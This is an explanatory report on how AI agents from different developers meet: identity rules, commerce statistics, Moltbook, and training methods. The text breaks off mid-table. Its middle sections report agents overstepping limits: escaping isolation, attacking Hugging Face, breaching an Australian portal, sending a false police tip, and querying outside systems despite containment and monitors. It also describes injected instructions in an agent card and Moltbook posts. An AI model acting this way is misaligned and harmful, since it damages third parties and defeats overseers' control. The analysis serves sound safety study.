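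NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers. The government's own agents present this problem too. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

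Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued guidance on adopting agents carefully. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on single agents, which organisations need before they can deal with contact between several agents.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty to inform people when they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues think agent identifiers could help companies meet it. But the duty protects people, so it doesn't obviously apply when a customer's agent writes to an insurer's agent and nobody reads the messages. Tomašev and colleagues mention a much stronger option, making it illegal to deal with unverified and unregistered agents.

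### Large platforms, privacy and borders

Rules about which agents may connect could protect the largest companies. Suppose certification costs £20,000 for each new version of an agent. That is 2p per user for a developer with a million users and £20 per user for a start-up with a thousand. A large platform might also run the identity system and refuse to recognise its rivals' identifiers. Chan and colleagues compare this to restaurant reviews, where a restaurant can't move its profile from Yelp to Google.

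A poor system could also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks doesn't verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Companies have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, partly because switching brings little benefit until many others switch.

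Supporters of rules reply that open standards would let agents from any developer find one another and trade. Tomašev and colleagues also propose identifiers that an agent's owner controls and can move between platforms. These would help a start-up keep its agent's reputation, but they wouldn't require platforms to admit the agent, as the disputes over Amazon and WhatsApp show. To protect smaller developers, the rules would probably have to make large platforms accept certificates from any approved issuer, and exempt agents that can do little harm from the most expensive checks.

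Identity systems also threaten privacy. Suppose someone with a serious illness has her agent ask twenty health insurers how they would cover it. If every request carries a permanent identifier linked to her name, all twenty learn about her illness before she buys anything. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked identifiers to find valuable targets.

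One answer is for her agent to reveal less. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, to prove that she lives in the insurer's country without giving her name. Tomašev and colleagues add that the proof can be new each time, which makes it hard for insurers to tell that two requests came from the same agent. But this also makes it harder to trace an agent that sends malicious messages, and victims can get a remedy only if somebody can connect the agent to a person. Chan and colleagues suggest an intermediary that would reveal her identity only when necessary, for instance for legal action. People would then have to trust the intermediary, and thieves would have a reason to target its records.

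In his interview with Filan, Chan favoured measures that society can tighten as evidence accumulates. An identifier could at first show only that an agent is involved, and later link to an accountable user if agents caused serious trouble. He was more worried about a switch that let an authority shut down any agent by its identifier. Such a switch would be hard to remove once developers had built it in, and a government could misuse it.

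The hardest problem for this view may be that open environments extend beyond any one country's jurisdiction. A British regulator can't inspect an agent running on a laptop abroad, but it can regulate the British insurer that the agent contacts. A law could forbid insurers to pay claims from unregistered agents, wherever those agents run, which would give anyone who wanted to claim through an agent a reason to register it.

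Countries can also agree on common rules. Reid and colleagues point to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow an international framework. Agents are harder to govern this way. Aircraft are expensive and have to land at an airport that a country controls, whereas anyone can copy an agent in minutes and run it almost anywhere. An agent that works through a customer's browser may also look like the customer to the insurer, which could then break the law without noticing.

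Such rules are therefore most likely to work where a regulated firm controls something that agents need, such as insurance money or medical records. They would have little effect on two unregistered agents that deal only with each other.

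## How often agents of different developers meet today

Rules for agents that meet in open environments are more urgent if such meetings are common, but nobody seems to publish a count of them. Companies and researchers count related things, such as the agents a firm has connected, agent cards on public websites, bot visits to web pages and purchases by agents. In 2026 some of these numbers were very large and others were close to zero, mainly because they were counts of different things.

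### Inside companies

The most direct evidence about companies comes from consultations for Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report, which found that companies rarely design agents to coordinate with one another. A firm may have several agents, but Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a firm deliberately connect them across business functions through a protocol. Such a connection might let the sales department's agent query the finance department's agent to check whether a customer had paid her last bill.

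In customer-facing systems, a router agent mostly hands work to a specialist without further discussion. Coding products go further, because one agent can split a programming job among several worker agents. But the workers usually belong to the same product as the agent that started them, so adding more of them doesn't create meetings between different developers' agents.

Agents with different principals can also meet through shared documents, calendars and code. For example, if one manager's assistant moves a meeting to Thursday afternoon, a colleague's assistant, from another developer, might move a clashing client call to Friday. The second agent has responded to the first, although neither sent a message and the firm's records contain only two calendar changes. This may be the most common kind of contact in offices, and it is hard to count. Whether the agents come from different developers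 depends on what the firm buys. Large suppliers now build agents into their office software, so a firm whose staff all use one supplier's software will mostly have that supplier's agents.

These findings come from a small group. The report lists ten people who gave advice on industry practice, and the firms consulted include insurers and financial companies, which have strong reasons to keep agents apart. If 5% of all firms had connected their agents across departments, a random sample of ten firms would have a 60% chance of including none (0.95 to the tenth power). If 20% had, the chance would be 11%. This is only a rough guide, because the ten people were not a random sample and some of them probably know about many firms. The consultations are good evidence that connected agents were not yet normal in mid-2026, but they are not enough to tell whether the rate was 1% or 5%.

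### Endorsing a protocol and running an agent

At least 150 organisations support A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, but an organisation can support it without running any agent that accepts work from outside. On A2A's first anniversary in April 2026, Google wrote that the community of agents using it was growing fast, but didn't say how many were in use. Its main example was Foldrun, an agent that predicts the shapes of proteins. A scientist can have Google's command-line agent send a protein sequence to Foldrun and wait for the result. Both agents appear to be Google's, and the drug company quoted in the announcement was still evaluating Foldrun.

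In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in a public index of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. In a 2026 survey they cite, 57% of professionals reported having agents in production. Many organisations therefore run agents, but very few publish an address where outside agents could find them.

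The search will have missed some agents. A company can give its card only to chosen partners, or list it in a private catalogue. The researchers' program also checked for every field that version 1.0 of A2A requires, so it may have discarded working cards in an older format. We can therefore learn little from the count about private links between companies that know each other, where a protocol is probably most useful. The count is much better evidence about the open web. Even if the true number of public cards were a hundred times higher, fewer than one domain in a thousand would have one, and a traveller's assistant looking for hotels' agents would nearly always find none.

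A card also only shows where to reach an agent, and the researchers didn't measure how many requests any of these agents received. Two people independently judged each card, then discussed the ten on which they disagreed. They classed 282 as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent. Whoever wrote it had included an instruction for any agent reading the description to make that product its top recommendation, even though few strangers' agents were likely to come across the card.

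### Bots on websites

Reports of web traffic give a very different impression, but most of the bots they count are not agents in the sense used here. In June 2026 bots made 57.4% of the web page requests that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, observed. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed that traffic to AI agents, but the total includes crawlers, which are programs that copy pages, and bots that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025 AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*.

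Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than a third of these requests came from crawlers that mix training with search or with work for agents. A training crawler can indirectly link its developer's AI to another company's by copying pages that the other company's model wrote. But it doesn't negotiate or ask for work, and the website would send the same page to a person.

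The security company HUMAN Security tracks agents that act on websites, such as by clicking links and filling in forms, separately from other AI traffic. Their traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, according to Fortune (2026). Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic, and the remaining third included both these agents and scrapers that collect data for other purposes. Without a starting count, the growth rate also doesn't show how common these agents are, since eightyfold growth could mean a rise from one visit a day to 80 or from a million to 80 million.

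Some figures for "AI traffic" count people rather than AI visitors. The software company Adobe reported that such traffic to American shops rose by 91% on Cyber Monday 2026, but Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts shoppers who click a link in an AI service. Adobe didn't disclose what share of all visits these were. Findings also differ on whether these shoppers are more likely to buy something. Adobe found that they were 72% more likely to than other visitors, but etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out that the analytics company Quantum Metric found them less likely to over the five days before (3.01% against an average of 3.82%).

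### What agents buy

Purchases are better evidence because companies can count them and compare them with a known total. In the week around Halloween 2026, Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries. AI agents booked four of the rides and ordered 500 meals, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). That is about 1.6 in every million. DoorDash, a delivery company, has also received only a few hundred orders from agents. Uber's chief executive said booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, so an agent can't save much time.

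Agents shop a little more than they order taxis. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) reports that they spent about $20 million in the busiest shopping week of the year through Link, a digital wallet owned by the payment company Stripe. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) compares this with the $40 billion in payments that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. On that basis, agents accounted for about 0.05% of the money. The share is somewhat uncertain, because the $40 billion figure is a year old and Link handles only some of the agent purchases that go through Stripe.

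Other measurements are higher but still small. The consultancy Bain & Company puts agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). The fraud-prevention company Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of all purchases (reported in CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*).

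Average daily spending through Link's wallet for agents rose nearly eightyfold between early September and mid-November, but it only doubled in the last month of that period (Inc. Russia, 2026). So it must have risen about fortyfold in the first six weeks or so. Meta launched Muse in September, so much of the early rise may have come from people trying a new product. But more than half of those who bought something through an agent did so again, which suggests that they weren't buying only out of curiosity.

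Agents' share of online spending probably fell on Black Friday. Their spending through Link rose by 95% from the Friday before, which was a record, but Americans' total online retail spending rose by about 245% over the same week, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to CoinTurk. The comparison is imperfect, because more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in mid-November went on travel, and people don't always wait for Black Friday to book travel.

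Estimates from companies that sell AI to shops deserve more caution. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of sales worldwide in the same week, almost 4,000 times what agents spent through Link. The prediction relies partly on assumptions about the market, and "influence" includes sales in which a person followed a recommendation and paid for the goods herself.

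In a Salesforce survey reported in IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent, but only 8% had let AI buy something for them. Even 8% could overstate how much people buy through agents, because it includes people who have let an agent buy something once but make nearly all their purchases themselves.

### Who or what answers the agent

As with hotel bookings, an agent can buy something without dealing with another AI system on the seller's side. Uber lets outside services connect through its developer tools. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that Walmart is opening a gateway for agents based on MCP, the protocol for connecting AI to tools and data. In the shopping service that OpenAI launched in November, the customer approves each purchase, and the shop receives a delivery address and contact details.

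Salesforce estimated that one retailer in three would have its own shopping agent on its website for the 2026 sales. But retailers built these agents mainly to help people choose products, and a visiting agent can ignore them and read the product pages. No published purchase figures separately count sales in which the buyer's agent exchanged messages with the shop's agent.

Very small payments are the most likely exception. CoinTurk reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. An agent might pay that much for one answer from an online service. These payments far outnumber the meals that agents ordered from Uber. Some of the sellers may be agents too, but the totals don't show how many. One badly written program could also make a million five-cent payments by itself.

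The New York Times reported in autumn 2026 that agents still dealt mainly with people, one at a time. Its main example of agents talking to each other was an experiment by Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor. While 22 founders and investors had dinner in New York, 14 of their agents talked in an online chatroom. Chang limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and told the agents to share only information their owners had approved. One guest enjoyed the transcript but said the agents "didn't achieve anything". Agents with different owners could hold a conversation, but somebody still had to organise it.

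### A model of meeting rates

In the earlier hotel-booking example, two agents meet in a share *a* × *b* of deals, where *a* is the share of buyers who use agents and *b* is the share of sellers who do. By the same arithmetic, meetings could stay rare for years and then quickly become common. Suppose three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents on each side. If buyers pick sellers at random, 62% of the meetings will be between agents from different developers.

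| Share of buyers, and of sellers, using agents | Deals between two agents | Deals between different developers' agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 16% | 9.9% |

If the use of agents doubled every year on both sides, the rows would represent four successive years. Agents would meet in no more than one deal in a hundred during the first two years, and most people would reasonably conclude that nothing was happening. By the fourth year, they would meet in about one deal in six. Since the first year, use on each side would have grown eightfold and meetings 64-fold, because the growth on the two sides multiplies.

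Real figures for 2026 are much less balanced. Based on Bain's figure, *a* is about 0.4% if it means agents' share of purchases. Salesforce estimates that a third of retailers have a shopping agent, so *b* is 33%. If every one of those shop agents dealt with every visiting agent, agents would meet in about 0.13% of purchases, and agents from different developers would meet in about 0.08%. The share of consumers who have ever let AI buy something, 8%, is the wrong figure for *a*, because the model is about deals and most of those people's deals don't involve an agent. Using it would make the result 20 times higher.

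If *b* really is a third already, it can at most triple, so meetings would grow roughly in line with agents' share of purchases, with little extra growth from the sellers' side. But if most shop agents never talk to visiting agents, the effective value of *b* is close to zero. Meetings could then rise very fast once shops let the two deal with each other, even if buyers' habits hardly changed.

Buyers' agents also don't choose shops at random. When Reuters tested Muse in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), the agent failed three times to buy a skincare set from Ulta, a cosmetics chain, and then bought one from Sephora. Both shops were partnering with Meta to connect with Muse. The advertising group Dentsu gave two agents a payment card and sent them to four large retailers. One retailer blocked all 158 requests and another let through three of nearly 150, according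 to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*.

Such choices can matter more than the number of people who use agents. In the first row of the table, 5% on each side use agents. If buyers' agents went only to shops that had agents, agents would meet in 5% of deals instead of 0.25%. If those shops blocked all buyers' agents, agents would never meet. Partnerships push the rate towards 5%, and blocks push it towards zero.

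Closed platforms, which admit only their own agents, could also make meetings between different developers' agents rarer, even if agents met more often overall. Suppose half of all sales took place on closed platforms, with an agent on each side, and buyers and sellers in the open half used agents at the rates in the table's last row. Agents would then meet in 58% of all sales (half of 100% plus half of 16%), but agents from different developers would meet in only 5%, about half as many as if every platform were open.

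China may be ahead in shopping with agents. Ant Group claims that AI Pay, a feature of its payment app Alipay, handled more than 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *120 Million AI Pay Transactions in a Single Week*. It is unclear how many of these an agent planned and how many were payments that a person requested through an assistant. In separate surveys cited by Reuters, 39% of Chinese shoppers had bought something with an agent, compared with 8% in the United States. If most of that buying stays inside a few large apps, China could be far ahead in using agents even though agents from different developers rarely meet there.

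A closed platform can also open to outside agents. If a platform with half of all sales admitted them on the same terms as other platforms do, meetings between agents of different developers could double within weeks, even if no one new started using an agent. Trends in consumer adoption wouldn't predict this change, because it would depend on one company's decision or a regulator's order.

### The figure that would settle the timing

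The most useful figure would be the share of completed online purchases in which the buyer's agent exchanged messages with a seller's agent from a different developer. It would leave out crawlers, people who follow a chatbot's link and agents that fill in an ordinary order form. Contact between agents through office calendars and documents would need a separate count. But every purchase leaves a payment record, so researchers could count the total and calculate a share instead of reporting growth from an unknown starting point.

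No single company has all the data needed to count these meetings. A payment company may know that an agent paid, while the shop knows whether its own agent answered. Walmart's plan to give each customer's agent a separate profile could help connect these records, since it would distinguish the agent's purchases from the customer's own. Large shops would also have to record who developed each agent, and enough of them would have to publish results to keep one retailer's policy from dominating the total.

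The count would need to be repeated, perhaps every quarter, because the growth rate matters more than the first result. Suppose the share were 0.08% at the end of 2026. It would reach 10% in about seven years if it doubled every year, and in about three and a half if it quadrupled. A year or two of quarterly counts would probably be enough to tell these two rates apart.

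## Whether more autonomous agents make contact that nobody planned

A count of purchases would miss any contact that neither an agent's principal nor its developer intended. Such contact could become more common as agents become more autonomous. But "autonomy" can mean at least three things, which affect contact differently.

### Longer tasks, wider permissions and freedom to choose

Contact between systems is easier to predict from how long an agent's tasks are, what its principal permits, and how freely it can choose its methods. Grading autonomy by how much the principal still has to do doesn't help much.

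*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) is mainly about the first of these. It defines autonomy as the most complex class of tasks that an agent can finish reliably without help. Agents have improved quickly by similar measures. Reid and colleagues reproduce a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. The limit rose from a few seconds for models from 2019 to between one and several hours for the best recent ones.

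An agent can also be more autonomous because its principal permits more. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for them. At the lowest of its five levels, an agent does a bounded task only when a person calls on it. At the third, it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision, and people can interrupt or reverse its actions. At the fifth, it acts on its own within agreed policies. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay in the first three levels. The permissions that matter most for contact are probably internet access, sending messages and using accounts.

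Two agents with the same task and permissions can still differ in how freely they choose their methods. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a hotel has a lift. An agent with little freedom might check the hotel's web page and report that it found nothing. An agent with more freedom might ask the hotel's chatbot, and two AI systems would then be in direct contact without the traveller having requested it.

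These three things don't have to increase together, because how independently an agent works is a design decision, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues.

A long task need not lead to any contact if the agent's permissions are narrow. An agent that checks a year of expense claims on a computer with no network connection, in a folder that no other agent uses, may take 10,000 steps without being able to reach another system. But an agent with permission to send email might make contact with another developer's agent within seconds by answering one message.

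Task length matters mainly because a longer task gives an agent more chances to reach another system, if its permissions allow contact at all. If each step has a probability *p* of reaching another system, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one contact in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a *p* of 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for a task of 100 steps and 63% for one of 1,000. If *p* is zero, length makes no difference. Freedom to choose methods can raise *p* because it gives the agent more ways to proceed, including some that its principal hasn't thought of.

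But this assumes that the limits on an agent work. An agent told to stay offline can still make contact if its computer has a connection. Removing the connection prevents contact whatever the agent tries. Developers can also wrongly believe they have prevented contact, as happened several times in 2026.

### Moltbook

People chose to let their agents meet strangers' agents on Moltbook, the message board for AI agents. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic groups, comment and vote through a programming interface, while people mostly watch (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2026). Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which started each agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. The agent read the board, decided whether to write something and stopped until the next round.

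An owner had to give her agent access to the site, and to do so again after a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours. She therefore planned for her agent to meet other agents, but she didn't have to choose which ones or approve what it wrote. Whether the contact was unplanned depends on whether one considers the permission or the individual exchange.

The site grew fast, reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number of registered agents above two million. By 31 July the agents had produced about 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). That averages about 17,600 posts a day, compared with nearly 43,000 a day at the end of January. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters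 report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how many independent agents took part. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone with the right key could also post as an agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats all participants as agents interacting without human involvement, but the site had no reliable way to ensure this.

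Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post fairly regularly, but the pattern is disrupted when its owner tells it to post something right away. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. The result is about 0.1 for gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours, and well above 1 for gaps of 12 minutes, 1 hour, 14 hours and 48 minutes.

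Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in a two-week period, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were ambiguous. Agents had attracted worldwide attention by claiming to be conscious, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Li traced six such phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

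The 15.3% figure is only a rough estimate of how many agents acted independently. An agent would look autonomous if its owner wrote "found a religion" into its settings and let it post on schedule. An unreliable computer could make an independent agent post at irregular times. Li tested the method on the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily tell her agent what to write.

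The exchanges were mostly shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that an agent who received a comment on its post almost never commented in return. Agents made 85.9% of first contacts by reading new posts. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* also found mainly one-way exchanges, with much less back-and-forth than on Reddit. Its data run to the end of July, so the pattern wasn't limited to the chaotic first weeks.

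The most popular threads on Moltbook have been about technical subjects, such as software bugs and what agents have permission to access, according to The New York Times. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* leaves open whether agents were superficially imitating human social life or interacting in a way that doesn't resemble it.

Even shallow contact can matter if an agent acts on what it reads. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action, and Li cites another that found attempts to plant instructions for other agents in 2.6% of the content. An agent that can only post on Moltbook can do little with such an instruction, but if it can also use its owner's mailbox, a stranger's post might affect what it sends to her colleagues. The owner may have granted these permissions separately, without considering what they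 allow together.

Moltbook is weaker evidence about contact between different developers' systems. Many of its users apparently ran the same agent software, so a conversation between two owners' agents may not involve systems from different developers.

People controlled the 14 agents' chat during the New York dinner much more closely. Chang set rules for it because she worried that the agents would say inappropriate things, do something harmful together or post so much that the chat crashed, according to The New York Times. Her own agent began by asking the others to introduce themselves, request a favour and offer one. Some misunderstood and asked a question instead of requesting a favour. The agents chose their own words, but people had planned the contact. One guest then decided to build an app where his company's agents could socialise with others, so the next contact will also depend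 on a person's decision.

### Agents that reached systems they weren't supposed to reach

Several incidents in 2026 come closer to contact that nobody planned:

- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines entered an Australian health-services portal without authorisation and opened some private files, but these contained no individual's personal data, according to the Australian authorities cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.
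- In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation made contact with one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposing a limited amount of private data.
- On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which never forwarded it to the police, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).
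- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported.
- In October, agents in a safety test by a company called Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, but accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

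The Australian and Philadelphia cases involved websites, so they don't show contact between AI systems. In July the agents did contact other agents, but all of them were OpenAI's. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents in the October test also exchanged messages with one another, but they were all part of the same test. The September case is the clearest example of an unplanned direct link to an outside AI system. If another company had built the chatbot, it was also contact between different developers' systems.

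That case also shows how freedom to choose methods can lead to contact. Mediafax reports that the agent's task was to identify who wrote a blog post from clues and fragments of text. Someone facing that task might well ask a chatbot for help. The agent's developer had intended to prevent this, but the task gave the agent a reason to try it.

Other developers' agents have behaved similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents running on the MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get around restrictions on websites during benchmark tests, though Transluce didn't establish that any succeeded. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

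### How unusual the settings were

The July agents worked under strange conditions. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) explains that between 30% and 40% of the test tasks were faulty, and that some were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI had also trained the models never to give up and rewarded them only for success. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, and OpenAI said that its products and customer data were unaffected.

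Some people therefore find the result unsurprising. Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, pointed out that OpenAI had taken an unusually persistent model, removed its cybersecurity safeguards and asked it to carry out an attack (Every, 2026). On this view, the agents did roughly what OpenAI had trained and told them to do, in an environment with flawed containment. Associated Press reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' security lapses.

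This explains much of the July case but less of the October test. According to Geekweek, the October agents had their built-in safeguards switched on, and nobody had asked them to attack anything. Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and had told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted mistakes, including not getting Epoch AI's permission beforehand. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

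The July and October agents both had tasks they couldn't complete and were under pressure to continue. This combination plausibly leads agents to look outside their assigned setting, but two incidents can't establish that. A better test would give identical agents either solvable or impossible tasks, then tell half of each group that they may give up and the other half to continue. If contact were common only among agents that had impossible tasks and orders to continue, developers could prevent much of it by letting agents report failure.

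Ordinary users can create a mild version of these conditions. A traveller might ask her agent for a beachfront room in Lisbon in August for €50 and tell it not to come back without one. Most agents would probably report failure or suggest a higher price. But the request is an ordinary one, and a user can't always know that what she wants is impossible. The Australian case also began with a task that a journalist or student might set.

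### Isolation takes work to maintain

The July case is good evidence against assuming that agents will stay separate unless somebody connects them. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, and it had more expertise and more reason to keep them apart than most companies would. Its agents still made contact and set up a message board, which its staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Qubit reports that an alarm on 27 June alerted engineers to unusual activity, but that they let the tests continue. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

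The best account of the attack comes from Redwood Research, which investigated it with METR and took no payment from OpenAI. But their investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents from training, so it can't show how often agents had made contact before.

OpenAI was quicker to notice the September contact. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent about 15 minutes after the outside contact, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found that this wasn't the first such contact, and that its monitors had underrated some of the others.

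Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences. The agents again found ways to reach the internet and to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Even so, developers seem to need to keep testing their agents' isolation as the agents improve.

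The number of agents matters too. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance at each step of finding a gap. Over 1,000 steps, one agent has about a 1% chance of finding one. Among 1,200 such agents, about 12 would be expected to do so. The real numbers are unknown, but this is a reason to expect such failures first at companies that run many copies at once. In July, agents that came across the message board could also join exchanges that others had started, so a single gap could affect hundreds of agents.

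### Ordinary products

These incidents are much weaker evidence about the agents people use at home and at work. During tests, developers may remove safeguards, run many copies side by side and set tasks far harder than a customer's. An agent asked to summarize a user's mail has little reason to look for another system. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds cases involving a German wiki and a gym booking website. It says none of these incidents has caused significant damage, but warns that more capable agents could do much more harm.

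Published counts also can't be turned into an incident rate for products. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations don't show how many tasks its agents completed without incident. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate of about 8% applies to those tests and can't be used to estimate how often agents act without authorisation when people use them for shopping.

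A low rate could still produce many contacts. If ordinary agents contacted a system outside their permissions once in a million tasks, a service that handled ten million tasks a day would have ten such contacts daily. No public figures show whether the true rate is higher or lower. Developers could estimate it by checking a random sample of tasks run under the settings that customers use, and they could report separately how often the other system was also an AI.

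Agents in ordinary products may make much more unplanned contact by acting within their permissions than by exceeding them. A user who gives an assistant access to her email and browser has already allowed it to answer another company's agent, even if she never expects to hear from one. Such an exchange wouldn't look like a security failure, so the assistant provider's monitors might not flag it.

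## How agents behave when they meet agents they were not built with

An assistant with permission to answer email may negotiate with an agent its developer has never seen. The developer will have tested the assistant with users, tools and perhaps copies of itself. The other agent may work from different assumptions about how to divide a task or which agent should give way. How well the two work together depends partly on the partners each had in training.

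### Copies, rivals and strangers

*In a multipolar scenario how do people expect systems to be*, a thread on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, is about how developers would train their systems to deal with those of other laboratories if several actors with different goals each ran powerful AI. The original poster suggested that a system might train against copies of itself, against copies of other laboratories' agents, alongside those agents in a simulator open to every developer, or against artificial partners with chosen properties. One commenter instead expected systems to keep learning after deployment, and so to learn from one another.

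Self-play, which means training an agent against copies of itself, requires nothing from competitors. Another reply called it very plausible because it had worked for AlphaZero, which plays board games such as chess, and OpenAI Five, which plays a video game. But both systems play competitive games. Hammond and colleagues explain that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can find a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. A chess program's strategy therefore doesn't need to depend on who built its opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold when two agents have to match their actions, because the right move for each depends on what its partner does.

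Training against rivals' agents would address this directly, but each firm would have to give its competitors a working copy of its agent, perhaps with private information hidden. Participants in the thread doubted that firms would do this without a special effort. They expected firms to guard their code closely and to be suspicious of any such proposal from a rival. Firms would be just as suspicious of a shared simulator, and somebody would also have to run it.

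A firm could now test its agent against several competitors' models without asking for their code, because anyone can rent the models already on sale. But the model is only part of an agent. A hotel chain's agent, for example, also has private instructions, tools and records, which could change how it bargains. The firm also couldn't test against models that its rivals hadn't released yet.

Learning after deployment needs no agreement between firms either, but the agent learns from real mistakes. That may be acceptable for hotel bookings, where thousands of failures would do little harm. It is a poor way to prepare for emergencies. One participant suggested that the people overseeing different systems could train them together in simulations of high-stakes encounters that agents will rarely have. Another objection was that data on rivals' systems would be sparse and soon out of date if the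 systems were improving fast. Developers may also prefer their agents to be hard to predict, because a hotel that knew when travellers' agents give in would charge travellers more.

Artificial partners avoid both the secrecy and the real mistakes, but the developer has to guess how unfamiliar agents will behave. If all the artificial partners are patient and polite, the agent may still do badly with an impatient or rude one.

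### Left or right

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to its own left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass and score 1. Otherwise, they block each other and score 0.

| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
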